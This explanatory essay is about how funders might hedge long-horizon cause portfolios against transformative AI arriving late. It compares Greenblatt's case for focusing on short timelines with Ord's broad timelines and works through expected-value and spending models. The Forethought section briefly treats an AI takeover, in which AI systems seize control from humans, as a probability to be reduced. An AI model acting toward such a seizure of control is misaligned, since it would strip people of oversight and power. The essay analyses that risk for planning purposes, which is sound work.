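# Hedging Cause Portfolios Against Late-Arriving Transformative AI

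## What it means to plan for late arrival

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it will. This uncertainty matters to governments and foundations, which put part of their money into things that pay off slowly, such as railways, nursery schools, the training of researchers and cuts in carbon emissions. A programme is long-horizon if most of its benefits come ten or more years after the money is spent. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, a metro line that opens in 2036 may serve a city that no longer works the way its planners assumed. If it arrives in 2060, or never, people will still need the metro line.

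Planning for late arrival means acting now so that the world has the infrastructure, skills and institutions it needs if transformative AI still hasn't arrived in the 2040s. It is a hedge in the financial sense, an investment that protects against one's main expectation being wrong. A funder's cause portfolio is the mix of causes it funds, and the hedge is the part that is useful if AI arrives late. Here, "early" means before 2031 and "late" means after 2040 or never, so the years 2031 through 2040 are neither.

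### What counts as arrival

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could itself be the driving technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

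Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. A system that greatly sped up science but was useless at everything else would be transformative by Karnofsky's definition, but it would be neither AGI nor superintelligence.

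Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blamed loose talk of a "4th industrial revolution" for readers' tendency to underestimate the size of the change the term describes. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change in these measures that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

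Other writers define transformative AI differently. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) defined it as AI that replaces humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set the threshold at growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) of at least three to five times the historical average. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four existing definitions, found them all somewhat ambiguous, and proposed a set of levels instead.

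These thresholds could fall years apart, so two forecasters who name 2032 and 2045 may disagree less than it seems. For somebody deciding whether to fund a railway, the threshold that matters is when the railway's benefits stop being worth what the planners expected, which may come well after a laboratory breakthrough. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarises the economist Ben Jones's explanation for such a delay, which is that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation.

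### Why one year makes a poor forecast

The arrival date is the year in which transformative AI appears, and a "timeline" is a forecast of that date. People usually state their timeline as a single year, but if they have thought about it, they hold a forecast distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible year and to transformative AI never arriving. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast was closer to this form. He put at least a 10% chance on arrival within twenty years, which is compatible with a 90% chance of a longer wait.

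For planning, the most convenient way to express a distribution over arrival dates is as survival probabilities, where each is the chance that transformative AI has *not* arrived by a given year. For illustration, the survival probability might be 55% at year 10, 38% at year 20, and 25% at year 40. The chance of arrival would then be 45% in the first decade, 17% in the second, and 13% in the following twenty years, with a 25% chance that it comes later or never.

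No single number summarizes this forecast well. The median, the point by which arrival becomes as likely as not, falls a little before year 13. A minister told "about thirteen years" will probably take it to mean "between ten and fifteen", but a smooth curve drawn through the figures puts only about a 9% chance on arrival between years 10 and 15. The first decade is the most likely one, though the odds are slightly against arrival then too. The average does not exist if there is any probability that transformative AI never arrives.

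The distribution of possible arrival dates is skewed, with a peak near the present and a long tail of later dates, because there is a limit to how soon transformative AI can arrive but none to how late. Two people can therefore hold the same distribution while one warns that the world may change within a few years and the other says the change will probably take over a decade. Both statements fit the distribution, and a plan based on only one of them would ignore close to half of the probability.

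### Weighing a programme by arrival date

The way to use the whole curve is to work out what a programme would be worth for each arrival date, multiply by the probability of that date, and add up:

*Expected value = Σ P(t) × V(t)*

Here *t* is a possible arrival date (including never), *P(t)* is the probability of arrival at *t*, and *V(t)* is the programme's value if transformative AI arrives then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on how to spend resources on making AI go well, splits the problem the same way. It calls the second factor "leverage", meaning the good that a unit of resources does given a particular arrival date.

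The leverage of an intervention can vary a great deal with when AI arrives. The note's scenarios use a narrower threshold, the full automation of AI research and development, and place it at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high-school and college students seems much less valuable in the 2027 scenario than in the other two, because the students would have no time to do anything. The same seems true of support for candidates for state office, who need years to reach more influential posts. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques look best in the 2027 scenario.

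We can apply the formula to the illustrative curve using a hypothetical programme that would produce one unit of benefit in each of years 10, 20 and 40. We assume that benefits stop when transformative AI arrives. An analyst who ignored AI would value the programme at three units.

| Arrival | Probability | Units received | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 10 | 45% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Between years 10 and 20 | 17% | 1 | 0.17 |
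| Between years 20 and 40 | 13% | 2 | 0.26 |
| After year 40, or never | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.18 |

The programme keeps 1.18 units out of three, or 39% of its naive value. (There is a shortcut when the payments are equal: average the survival probabilities for the years in which they fall.)

A long-horizon programme can still be the better choice after a 61% cut, depending on the alternative. A fast programme that delivers all its benefits this year loses nothing to AI. If the long-horizon programme was three times better per dollar before the adjustment, it is still about 18% better afterwards. The break-even ratio is roughly 2.5, so a slow programme that started out only twice as good would now be worse. Gaps of this size are not unusual. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that launched a fund in May 2026 to compare charities across fields, notes that the things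 donors can fund differ dramatically in cost-effectiveness even within one field.

In the right-hand column of the table, nearly two-thirds of the programme's remaining value (0.75 out of 1.18) comes from worlds in which arrival takes more than forty years, though these have only a 25% probability. Including worlds with arrival between years 20 and 40 raises the share to 86%. The programme hardly matters in the other worlds, so there is little point in designing it for them. A funder who backs it should be wary of features that only make sense in 2026 and should want it to work in the 2040s and 2060s, under governments and with technologies that nobody can predict today.

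Many funders already discount future benefits, and slightly raising the discount rate might seem enough to account for late-arriving transformative AI. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the charity evaluator's discount rate of 4% a year, of which 1.4 percentage points covered the chance that some major change would wipe out the expected benefits. The essay used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, then eighteen years away, or 3.8% a year if spread evenly. On that basis, it raised the total discount rate to 7%, which reduced the estimated cost-effectiveness of charities that treat children for intestinal worms by 45–46%. When it instead used a survey of AI researchers whose median was 2059, it set the rate at 5%, which reduced the estimate by 19%.

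So the forecast matters a lot for programmes of this sort. But the essay also concedes that a constant annual rate has the wrong shape, and that a proper model would track the probability of no major change by each year. The illustrative curve puts that probability at 55% in year 10 and 25% in year 40. A constant rate that matches the curve at year 10 would give 30% at year 20 and only 9% at year 40. The programme would then appear to keep 31% of its value instead of 39%. About two-thirds of that error would come from undervaluing the benefit in year 40, which is the kind of benefit a hedge against late arrival is meant to provide.

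### Benefits that outlast arrival

The example assumed that a programme's benefits end as soon as transformative AI arrives, which is too harsh for many programmes. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* gives three reasons to expect this. A well-behaved superintelligence might solve the problem the programme addresses, a badly behaved one might leave nobody alive to benefit, or the upheaval might be so great that plans made beforehand no longer apply.

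The essay argues that probably none of these is strong enough to justify writing off whole fields of work. Its main example is factory farming. AI might invent a way to grow meat cheaply without animals, but somebody would have to build the plants, people have been hesitant to switch, and companies with money in factory farms will have AI as well. A commenter replied that, with enough capital, the plants could be built in parallel, perhaps within a couple of years. One of the essay's writers accepted this and shifted the emphasis to social and legal barriers. That seems to be the stronger argument, because there is plenty of evidence that people refuse to change what they eat and little evidence so far about how fast an advanced AI could build the plants.

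The kind of benefit a programme produces also matters. Commenters on the GiveWell essay pointed out that a child who survives malaria is still alive after transformative AI arrives, and may then live longer and better than anyone now expects. The main reason to discount life-saving work is therefore the risk of extinction or global catastrophe. A higher income, by contrast, would probably be worth less if everyone were about to become rich, though the poorest countries could wait years before they felt much effect.

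If a fraction *r* of each benefit survives arrival, the programme in the example keeps 39% plus *r* times the remaining 61%, or about 70% when *r* is one half. *r* can also exceed one, which means the benefit is worth more after arrival. Controls on the ingredients of biological weapons may be only a decent investment today, while a lack of knowledge holds back most would-be attackers, but a much better one once AI supplies that knowledge. Applying a single "AI discount" to all work outside AI would miss such differences.

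### Two ways to be wrong

A funder with a fixed budget cannot fully prepare for every possible arrival date, so it risks being wrong whether it bets on early or late arrival.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on the same two programmes. The fast programme yields 100 units of good whatever happens. The slow one yields nothing if AI arrives before year 10, and 300 units if it arrives after year 40. If the funder puts everything into the fast programme and transformative AI doesn't arrive for forty years, it ends up with 200 units less than the slow programme would have yielded, a gap decision theorists call regret. If it puts everything into the slow programme and AI arrives in year 5, its regret is 100 units.

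The numbers depend on the assumed ratio between the programmes, and they omit a possible loss on each side. A country that stops training teachers and engineers because it expects machines to replace them cannot recover the lost twenty years in 2046, however much money it saved. Some spending can also influence how the arrival of transformative AI goes, for instance by making a catastrophe less likely. If that spending has to happen before an early arrival, the loss from betting on a late one could be far more than 100 units.

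People disagree about how to weigh these errors, and there are four main positions. Some would concentrate on early arrival, because the world is least prepared for it and each dollar or hour of work may change the most. Others would spread their resources over all the plausible arrival dates, because each additional dollar spent preparing for any one date does less good than the previous dollar. A third group considers the probabilities too contested to build on, and thinks it safer to choose the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. A fourth group would plan as usual, and can cite RAND, the American policy research institute, which observes that AI's economic impact may take time to play out, as it did with earlier transformational technologies.

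## The case for concentrating on early arrival

People can favour concentrating on early arrival without believing that it is likely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this case in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that everyone should plan for a broad range of arrival dates. Greenblatt agreed about the range but thought that most people working on AI risk, or at least most of the talent, should focus on its near end, because "short timelines have more leverage".

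Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Multiplier, a newsletter that builds on his argument, converts these periods to September 2028 and March 2031. Since this milestone would probably come before transformative AI, someone could accept his forecast and still expect the wider world to change after 2031. Greenblatt said that experts disagree about these dates and that the arguments for his view aren't clear-cut.

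### Why early worlds might offer more leverage

One reason to concentrate on early arrival is that one more researcher adds more when fewer others have worked on the problem. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, most of the people who will have worked on making it safe are already doing so, whereas by 2045 governments and universities will have had almost two decades to join in.

Dividing work evenly between early and late arrival now can also leave early arrival with less work overall. Suppose that only 500 people will ever work on the problem, and that AI will arrive in either ten or twenty years, with equal odds. If ten years pass without AI, all 500 will spend the next decade preparing for the later date, whatever they did before. Splitting the first decade evenly would then give the later date three times as many hours as the earlier one. To make the totals equal, they would have to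 spend the whole first decade on the earlier date.

I would not put too much weight on this example, since equal hours aren't a goal in themselves and an hour in the second decade may be a poor substitute for one in the first. A treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate, for instance, would come too late if talks started in year ten.

Greenblatt also thinks the risk is higher if AI arrives early, and that effort usually achieves more where the risk is higher. For illustration, suppose a catastrophe is 30% likely if AI arrives early and 5% likely if it arrives late. An effort that removes a tenth of the risk would then do six times as much good in the early case. This assumes that the effort removes the same fraction in both cases, but if AI were only a year away, people outside the leading companies and governments might be unable to change much.

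Worlds where AI arrives early are also easier to plan for. If AI arrives in 2028, we can make a good guess at which companies will build it, what techniques they will use and who will be president of the United States. Greenblatt adds that people may think better about problems that are close and concrete. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected the blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two.

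Multiplier shows how much these arguments could matter. It starts with the share of important AI decisions that might fall in each period, using rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. It then triples the weight of the period before 2029, cuts that of the period after 2036 to a third, and rescales the weights to total 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight for leverage | Share after weighting |
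|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The weights turn the smallest share into the largest, but they are the least certain part of the calculation. They come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving on a somewhat different question, and according to the newsletter they could be totally wrong. If we use weights of 1.5 and two-thirds instead, the four shares become 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%, and there is no longer a case for concentrating on any one period. Forethought estimates that leverage peaks later for some kinds of work.

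The newsletter applies the weights to a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that would make its holder 40% more effective each year through 2036. With the unweighted shares, the degree scores 63 points and going straight to work scores 60. With the weights, the degree scores 60 and work scores 87, because the student would be in class during the years that count most. This is a serious argument against slow training meant to influence AI. It applies much less to training nurses, because patients will need care as much in 2035 as in 2028.

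Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that perhaps a large share of the work should go towards making the world after AI as good as possible, beyond just avoiding catastrophe, and that this work may have more leverage if there is more time. He currently accepts neither claim, but says he is very uncertain.

### Does the work keep its value if AI is late?

Greenblatt expects work on short timelines to transfer "pretty well" to longer ones and rarely do much harm there, while he considers work designed for long timelines less useful if AI comes soon. If he is right, concentrating on early arrival is less risky, because the work would still be useful if AI arrived late.

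Some AI safety work that would help if transformative AI arrives early could also help if it arrives late. A method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors would help in 2028 and might well help in 2045. The same is true of rules on how AI companies test their systems. People who do this work also gain skills they can use on later problems. By contrast, an international inspection regime that takes fifteen years to establish achieves little if AI arrives in three. If this pattern holds, focusing on early arrival brings the benefit in worlds where AI arrives early and gives up little in worlds where it arrives late.

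There are exceptions in both directions. Safety methods designed for today's systems could become obsolete if later AI works on different principles. A reader also challenged Greenblatt's claim that a short-term focus rarely does harm, pointing out that AI companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify racing to take the lead. In the other direction, Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme may be useful if transformative AI arrives early, because people could hand it to AI systems to continue. Long-horizon research would then transfer better than Greenblatt supposes, provided that those systems are trustworthy and there is time to use them.

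I think the bigger problem is that work on early arrival may keep much of its value in a late world and still be far from the best thing to have done. Ord gave Wiblin the example of building a European alternative to American AI. This would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away. Anyone who only ever planned two years ahead would never start it.

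The argument so far concerns work on AI itself, and it is much weaker when applied to ordinary long-horizon programmes.

A measles vaccination campaign transfers well in one respect, since the lives it saves can outlast the arrival of AI. But it doesn't accumulate the way research does. Children born in 2040 will need their own doses, along with nurses and refrigerated transport to deliver them, and a one-off purchase of vaccine in 2027 provides none of these. The leverage arguments mostly don't apply either. A dose is no more effective if AI will arrive in 2029, and donors don't neglect measles more in that case. The greater risk in worlds where AI arrives early even counts against the campaign, as it does against other life-saving work.

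A city cannot build an early version of a railway. If it expects AI soon, it could buy buses instead, but it will have scrapped them by 2045. Or it could wait until 2031 to see whether AI arrives, and only then start the ten-year project. The line would open in 2041, whereas starting in 2026 would have opened it in 2036, so passengers would lose five years of service. A city might reasonably accept this loss in exchange for more information, but nothing in Greenblatt's argument about AI safety offsets it.

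So the transfer argument is a reason to favour near-term projects within AI safety, and perhaps to move money into that field. It isn't a reason for a health ministry to swap slow programmes for fast ones, which would make sense only if the slow programmes' benefits might arrive too late to matter.

### Fast and slow giving

Some donors to global health find this case persuasive. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) describes a biologist in their thirties who had pledged to give to charity and had no particular skills to offer AI safety. The biologist reasons that if superintelligence comes soon, by 2040 they will either be dead or have much less left to help with, so it seems better to give now.

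Tristan Cook, who replied in the same discussion, had modelled this choice some years earlier for funders of global health and animal welfare. He divided their options into fast and slow interventions. A fast intervention, such as pain medicine, works immediately but has little effect afterwards. A slow one, such as better schooling or an animal welfare law, produces benefits for years. Cook thought most of the best options in these fields were slow. But if AGI (his threshold) was a year away and ended those later benefits, funders should compare options only by their first-year benefits, and some fast options would probably be better.

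The model follows a fund with money *M*, which earns a return *r* and pays for fast interventions at a rate *f* and slow ones at a rate *s*:

*dM/dt = rM − f − s*

The slow spending builds up a stock *S* of projects that are still producing benefits:

*dS/dt = g(s) − δS*

Here *g(s)* is what the spending adds to the stock, with diminishing returns, and *δ* is the rate at which old projects wear off. The fund benefits from its fast spending and from the stock until AGI arrives. The problem is to find the schedule of *f* and *s* with the highest expected total benefit.

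In Cook's main example, a fast intervention does five times as much good as a slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run. With a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, the best schedule includes both kinds. Moving the 50% point to 2030 shifts money towards the fast kind. However, some of the fast spending is unrelated to AI and happens because the fund has already paid for the best slow opportunities.

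The same ratios let us estimate when fast interventions become better outright. Suppose a slow intervention yields one unit of good in its first year and then wears off by 5% a year, for a total of 20 units, while a fast one yields five units at once. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the two break even when that chance is about 16%, which puts the median arrival date about four years away. Cook's example also includes a 3% annual discount for factors such as other risks to humanity, which moves the break-even median to about five years away.

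That is almost exactly Greenblatt's median for the automation of AI research. Even a funder who shares his forecast would be close to indifferent between the two kinds of programme, and would lean towards slow ones if they expected the effects on ordinary life to take a few years longer. A long tail of possible late dates also favours slow programmes. However, Cook chose these ratios for illustration and warned that the model is sensitive to its inputs. A programme that takes ten years to produce anything, such as a railway, would do much worse than one that starts helping in its first year.

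Cook's advice was fairly modest. Funders should allow for AGI when they evaluate slow programmes, and should spend somewhat faster than they otherwise would. They should also consider building the means to spend everything on fast interventions if they get a clear warning that AGI is about a year away. In his example, there is a 50% chance of such a warning.

The last suggestion drew the sharpest criticism. Jackson Wagner commented that a funder who saw AGI coming and spent all its money on quick relief, rather than on preparing for the change or influencing it, "almost seems like parody". Cook replied that the idea would probably become more palatable as AGI approached, and that with so much money set aside for these causes, even a small chance of needing the plan made it worth some thought. Another commenter suggested spending that would make sense only in the final year. If a benevolent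 superintelligence might soon cure most diseases, it could be worth buying cheap bed nets that last twelve months, or funding a year of HIV treatment that would be too expensive to fund for a lifetime.

Both men had softened their positions when the argument resumed in the ScienceMon discussion. Wagner said he had aimed his argument at giant funders, and he called individual donations to effective health charities admirable. He also proposed looking for projects between global health and AI safety, such as reforming drug approval so that AI-driven medical advances reach patients sooner. Cook conceded that "dumping" money at the last minute was "a bit silly", but still thought it reasonable to save less and give faster.

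I find Wagner's objection convincing for a funder that is free to choose its causes, because reducing the risk from AGI would presumably be worth more at that point than a year of pain relief. It is less convincing for a fund that has promised its donors to spend on health or animals. But such a fund might never get the warning. Ord told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out that transformative AI had already been developed behind closed doors, though he thought this unlikely. Charities also can't usefully spend a sudden large increase in funding unless they already have staff and supply lines, which take years to build, so preparation for a fast programme would have to start years earlier.

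### How fast to spend

How quickly to spend is a separate question from what to spend on. In one simple model, a group of donors has a fixed amount of capital and decides each decade how much to spend on AI safety research and how much to keep invested. If they have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, everyone survives and the donors can use the remaining money for other good things. If they haven't, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough.

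| Median arrival date | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| Ten years away | About 5% of capital a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

An earlier date means faster spending, but the highest rate, 5% a year, is lower than one might expect from a model in which spending too little can kill everyone. At that rate, the donors would still have about 60% of their original capital after ten years, even without investment returns.

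The donors hold so much back partly because the model gives value to money left over after AGI. When an earlier version gave it none, they spent a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions spent everything at a certain point. So the best pace of spending depends heavily on what money can do after AGI arrives. The ScienceMon discussion included two opposing views on this, neither with much evidence. Caleb Maresca argued for saving, because AI might make human labour almost worthless and leave billions of people in need while returns on capital rise. Cook guessed that the most likely outcome was human disempowerment or extinction, and that even good outcomes might be too strange for personal wealth to matter.

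When people are the scarce resource, the model can favour delaying research. Its creator tried a case in which the field had 1% of the labour it needed, recruitment and training yielded 20% a year, and the median arrival date was 2050. The best plan was to only build up the workforce until 2050 and then start research. This is close to the opposite of Greenblatt's advice, but it assumes a much later date than his, and the creator wasn't sure that the model handled labour correctly. The result suggests that the case for immediate work depends on the field growing slowly, or on AI arriving before that growth can help.

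A funder may be able to choose a spending pace before experts agree on a forecast. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. For a funder that was almost certain of the wrong forecast, switching to the right schedule improved the outcome by very roughly 20–40%. But when the funder's confidence in either forecast shifted by less than ten percentage points, the gain from changing the schedule was close to zero, and even a shift from 40% to 60% made very little difference. These results depend on Cook's guesses about the other inputs, such as how quickly returns to spending diminish.

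If the result is roughly right, it is reassuring, because the forecasts behind this view are unstable. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029. Later that year, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that very short timelines looked about half as likely as before. By the spring of 2026, he had raised his estimate from around 15% to just under 30%. The main reason he gave, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), was that AI systems had completed software projects that would take a person months or years, so long as the results were easy to check. A funder that already took both early and late dates seriously would probably have had little reason to change its rate of spending after either update.

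## The case for a portfolio spread over all arrival dates

Greenblatt was replying to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by Toby Ord. Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Experts who have followed AI for years still disagree, often by decades, about when it will transform the world. Sensible forecasts and plans therefore have to allow for most of the dates those experts defend.

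When two equally good experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, each should expect the other to have the better estimate about half the time. Someone who is confident in a narrow range of dates must instead think it very unlikely that a well-informed colleague with a different range has the better estimate. The experts also come from different fields and rely on different evidence, and no one person is well placed to judge all of it.

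Even people known for predicting early dates spread their probability widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord splits the forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later terms. On this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of choosing the wrong one.

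In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compared the planning problem to that of a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. If the eruption is one year away, the town needs an evacuation plan, because it has no time to build earthworks to divert the lava. If it is ten years away and the town has planned only to evacuate, it will have wasted the time it had to build the earthworks. Ord worries that ministers who hear "we don't know" will assume whichever date suits them, or will wait for the experts to agree. He thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will be possible.

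Ord would lean somewhat further towards early arrival than the raw probabilities suggest, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to hedge against early arrival. People who already work on AI safety may have gone too far, from hedging against it to betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone in the field is working on.

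A broad forecast doesn't lead to a mixed plan by itself, as Greenblatt's position shows. To answer him, Ord needs to show that slow projects can make up for the risk of finishing too late. He also needs a reason not to plan only for the date where probability times leverage is highest.

### What a slow project loses

Ord's main example is writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the planning, publishing deal, writing, wait for the publisher, and a year or more for readers to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value he would have expected ignoring AI, and it needs to be only 1.25 times as good as the best quick project to be the better choice.

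Ord describes much larger differences in the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, where he says it is "just not that uncommon" for a slower project or career to have ten times the impact of the quick alternatives. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who pledge part of their income to effective charities. When Allan Dafoe told him about AI governance ten years ago, Ord had to ask what the term meant, but the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

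These examples are successes, and most people who try to start a movement or a field don't get nearly so far. They also come from a period in which transformative AI didn't arrive, so we can't use them to estimate how often a slow project will be too late. But they show that the rewards can be very large, which is all Ord needs to reject a blanket rule against slow projects.

The 80% figure is somewhat high because it is based on all the book's benefits arriving in year five, whereas a successful book influences people for years. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, twelve years away, so a benefit that arrives then keeps only half its value. If the book's influence were spread evenly between years five and twelve, it would keep about 65% of its value.

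Ord also concedes that the greater neglect of AI safety today sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. Suppose this neglect makes an hour of immediate safety work three times as valuable. A slow project that keeps 80% of its value would then have to be 3.75 times as good as the quick one, before either adjustment, to match it.

Taking both effects into account, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time. This depends on how much better people's best options are than their second-best ones. Ord offers no data on that, saying only that it is not uncommon for the best to be several times better. A person with two roughly equal options should usually take the faster one.

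This is closer to Greenblatt's position than the public disagreement suggests. If half of all slow plans should give way to quicker ones, many people should change what they are doing. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he agreed with many of Greenblatt's points but that they didn't apply to everyone. A theorist working on AI safety might well do better to focus on the next few years, but someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 would have good reason to keep going.

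### How leverage changes with the date

Forethought's research note from January 2026 tries to estimate how leverage varies with the arrival date. It starts from a simple product:

*Value of the future = p × v*

Here *p* is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, and *v* is how good the future would be if we avoid one. Safety research that raises *p* by a small amount *Δp* adds *Δp × v*, which the note calls takeover impact. Work that raises *v* by *Δv*, such as making it harder for a small group to stage a coup with AI, adds *p × Δv*, which the note calls trajectory impact.

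The arguments for concentrating on early arrival mostly concern *Δp*, but the benefit also depends on *v*. Preventing a takeover is worth less if the survivors will probably end up under a dictatorship.

The note applies this to its three scenarios for the full automation of AI research. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely automates it first, and progress then speeds up abruptly. By 2045, China is as likely to lead as the United States, and the acceleration is probably slower. Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated *v* by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on no takeover having occurred and on the preceding conditions holding.

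| Condition | 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2035 (Mia / Will) | 2045 (Mia / Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything does not happen | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
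| Those values survive further reflection and bargaining with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as the note reports it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth about 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027, and 55–90% more than in 2045. The main problem with 2027 is that sudden progress could let a few people seize power, and the main problem with 2045 is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence.

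The numbers are very rough. The writers call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that on a different day they could easily have rated the 2027 scenario the best of the three. They had started out expecting later dates to be better. The low value for 2045 also depends heavily on a judgement about how China would use its power two decades from now. Mia also seems to have made an arithmetic slip. Her four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce her 93% advantage for 2035 to about 75%.

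Mia's figure for 2027 is almost five times Will's, mostly because she is more optimistic about people's values. But only the ratios between dates affect where to work, and the two differ less on those. They worked on the note together and borrowed arguments from each other, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the ratios are right.

#### Where this puts different kinds of work

On these estimates, someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good there. According to the note, it is plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. If so, Greenblatt's advice still holds for the people he mainly had in mind.

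Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. By 2035, they could have built those organisations and might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research under human control. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by between two and six. Other funders and governments would probably have joined in by then, leaving fewer good opportunities, but on balance the note advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

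Work to improve the future given that there is no takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is automated ten or more years from now, because *p* is probably higher for later dates and the improvement is therefore more likely to matter. The note leaves open whether *Δv* would be larger or smaller. People would understand the problems better and have more money, but today's safety community would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

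The advantage from *p* alone may be modest. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% on an early date and 95% on a late one, the same improvement would be worth 36% more on the late date. A drop of about a quarter in what people could achieve would cancel that out. So the result gives some support to the objection to his view that Greenblatt found most sympathetic, but it is far from decisive.

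Some of the work that would matter more if transformative AI arrives late has to start early. The note's example is a robust AI safety field in China, which would probably take a long time to build.

None of these estimates covers ordinary long-horizon programmes, whose leverage rises the later AI arrives. A funder that supports both kinds of work may therefore find that a later arrival lowers the leverage of some grants and raises that of others.

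### Why a funder indifferent to risk should spread

A funder can have a reason to spread its money over several arrival dates even if, unlike investors, it isn't trying to avoid large losses. Each further dollar spent preparing for one date usually does less good than the one before. This matters to a funder that wants to do as much good as possible on average, even though such a funder should be willing to accept a coin toss between saving 200 lives and saving none in place of saving 100 for certain.

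Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, the fund has $100 million, and money aimed at one date is useless if AI arrives on the other. If returns are constant, with each million yielding one unit of good, the expected total is 50 units however the fund divides the money. Splitting it removes the risk of ending up with nothing but doesn't raise the average. Now suppose that returns diminish, so that the good done is the square root of the number of millions spent on the correct date. Putting everything on one date yields 10 units half the time, or 5 on average. An even split yields about 7.1 units on either date, which is 41% more than that average, so the fund should prefer the split even if it is indifferent to risk.

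More generally, let *pᵢ* be the probability of scenario *i*, *Lᵢ* the leverage there, and *xᵢ* the amount spent on it. The funder wants to maximise

*Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ × f(xᵢ)*

where *f* describes how the good done grows with spending. With constant returns, *f(x) = x*, and the best plan puts the whole budget on the scenario with the largest product of probability and leverage. It does so even if that product is only 1% larger than the next. Under this assumption, a broad forecast gives no support to a mixed portfolio at all.

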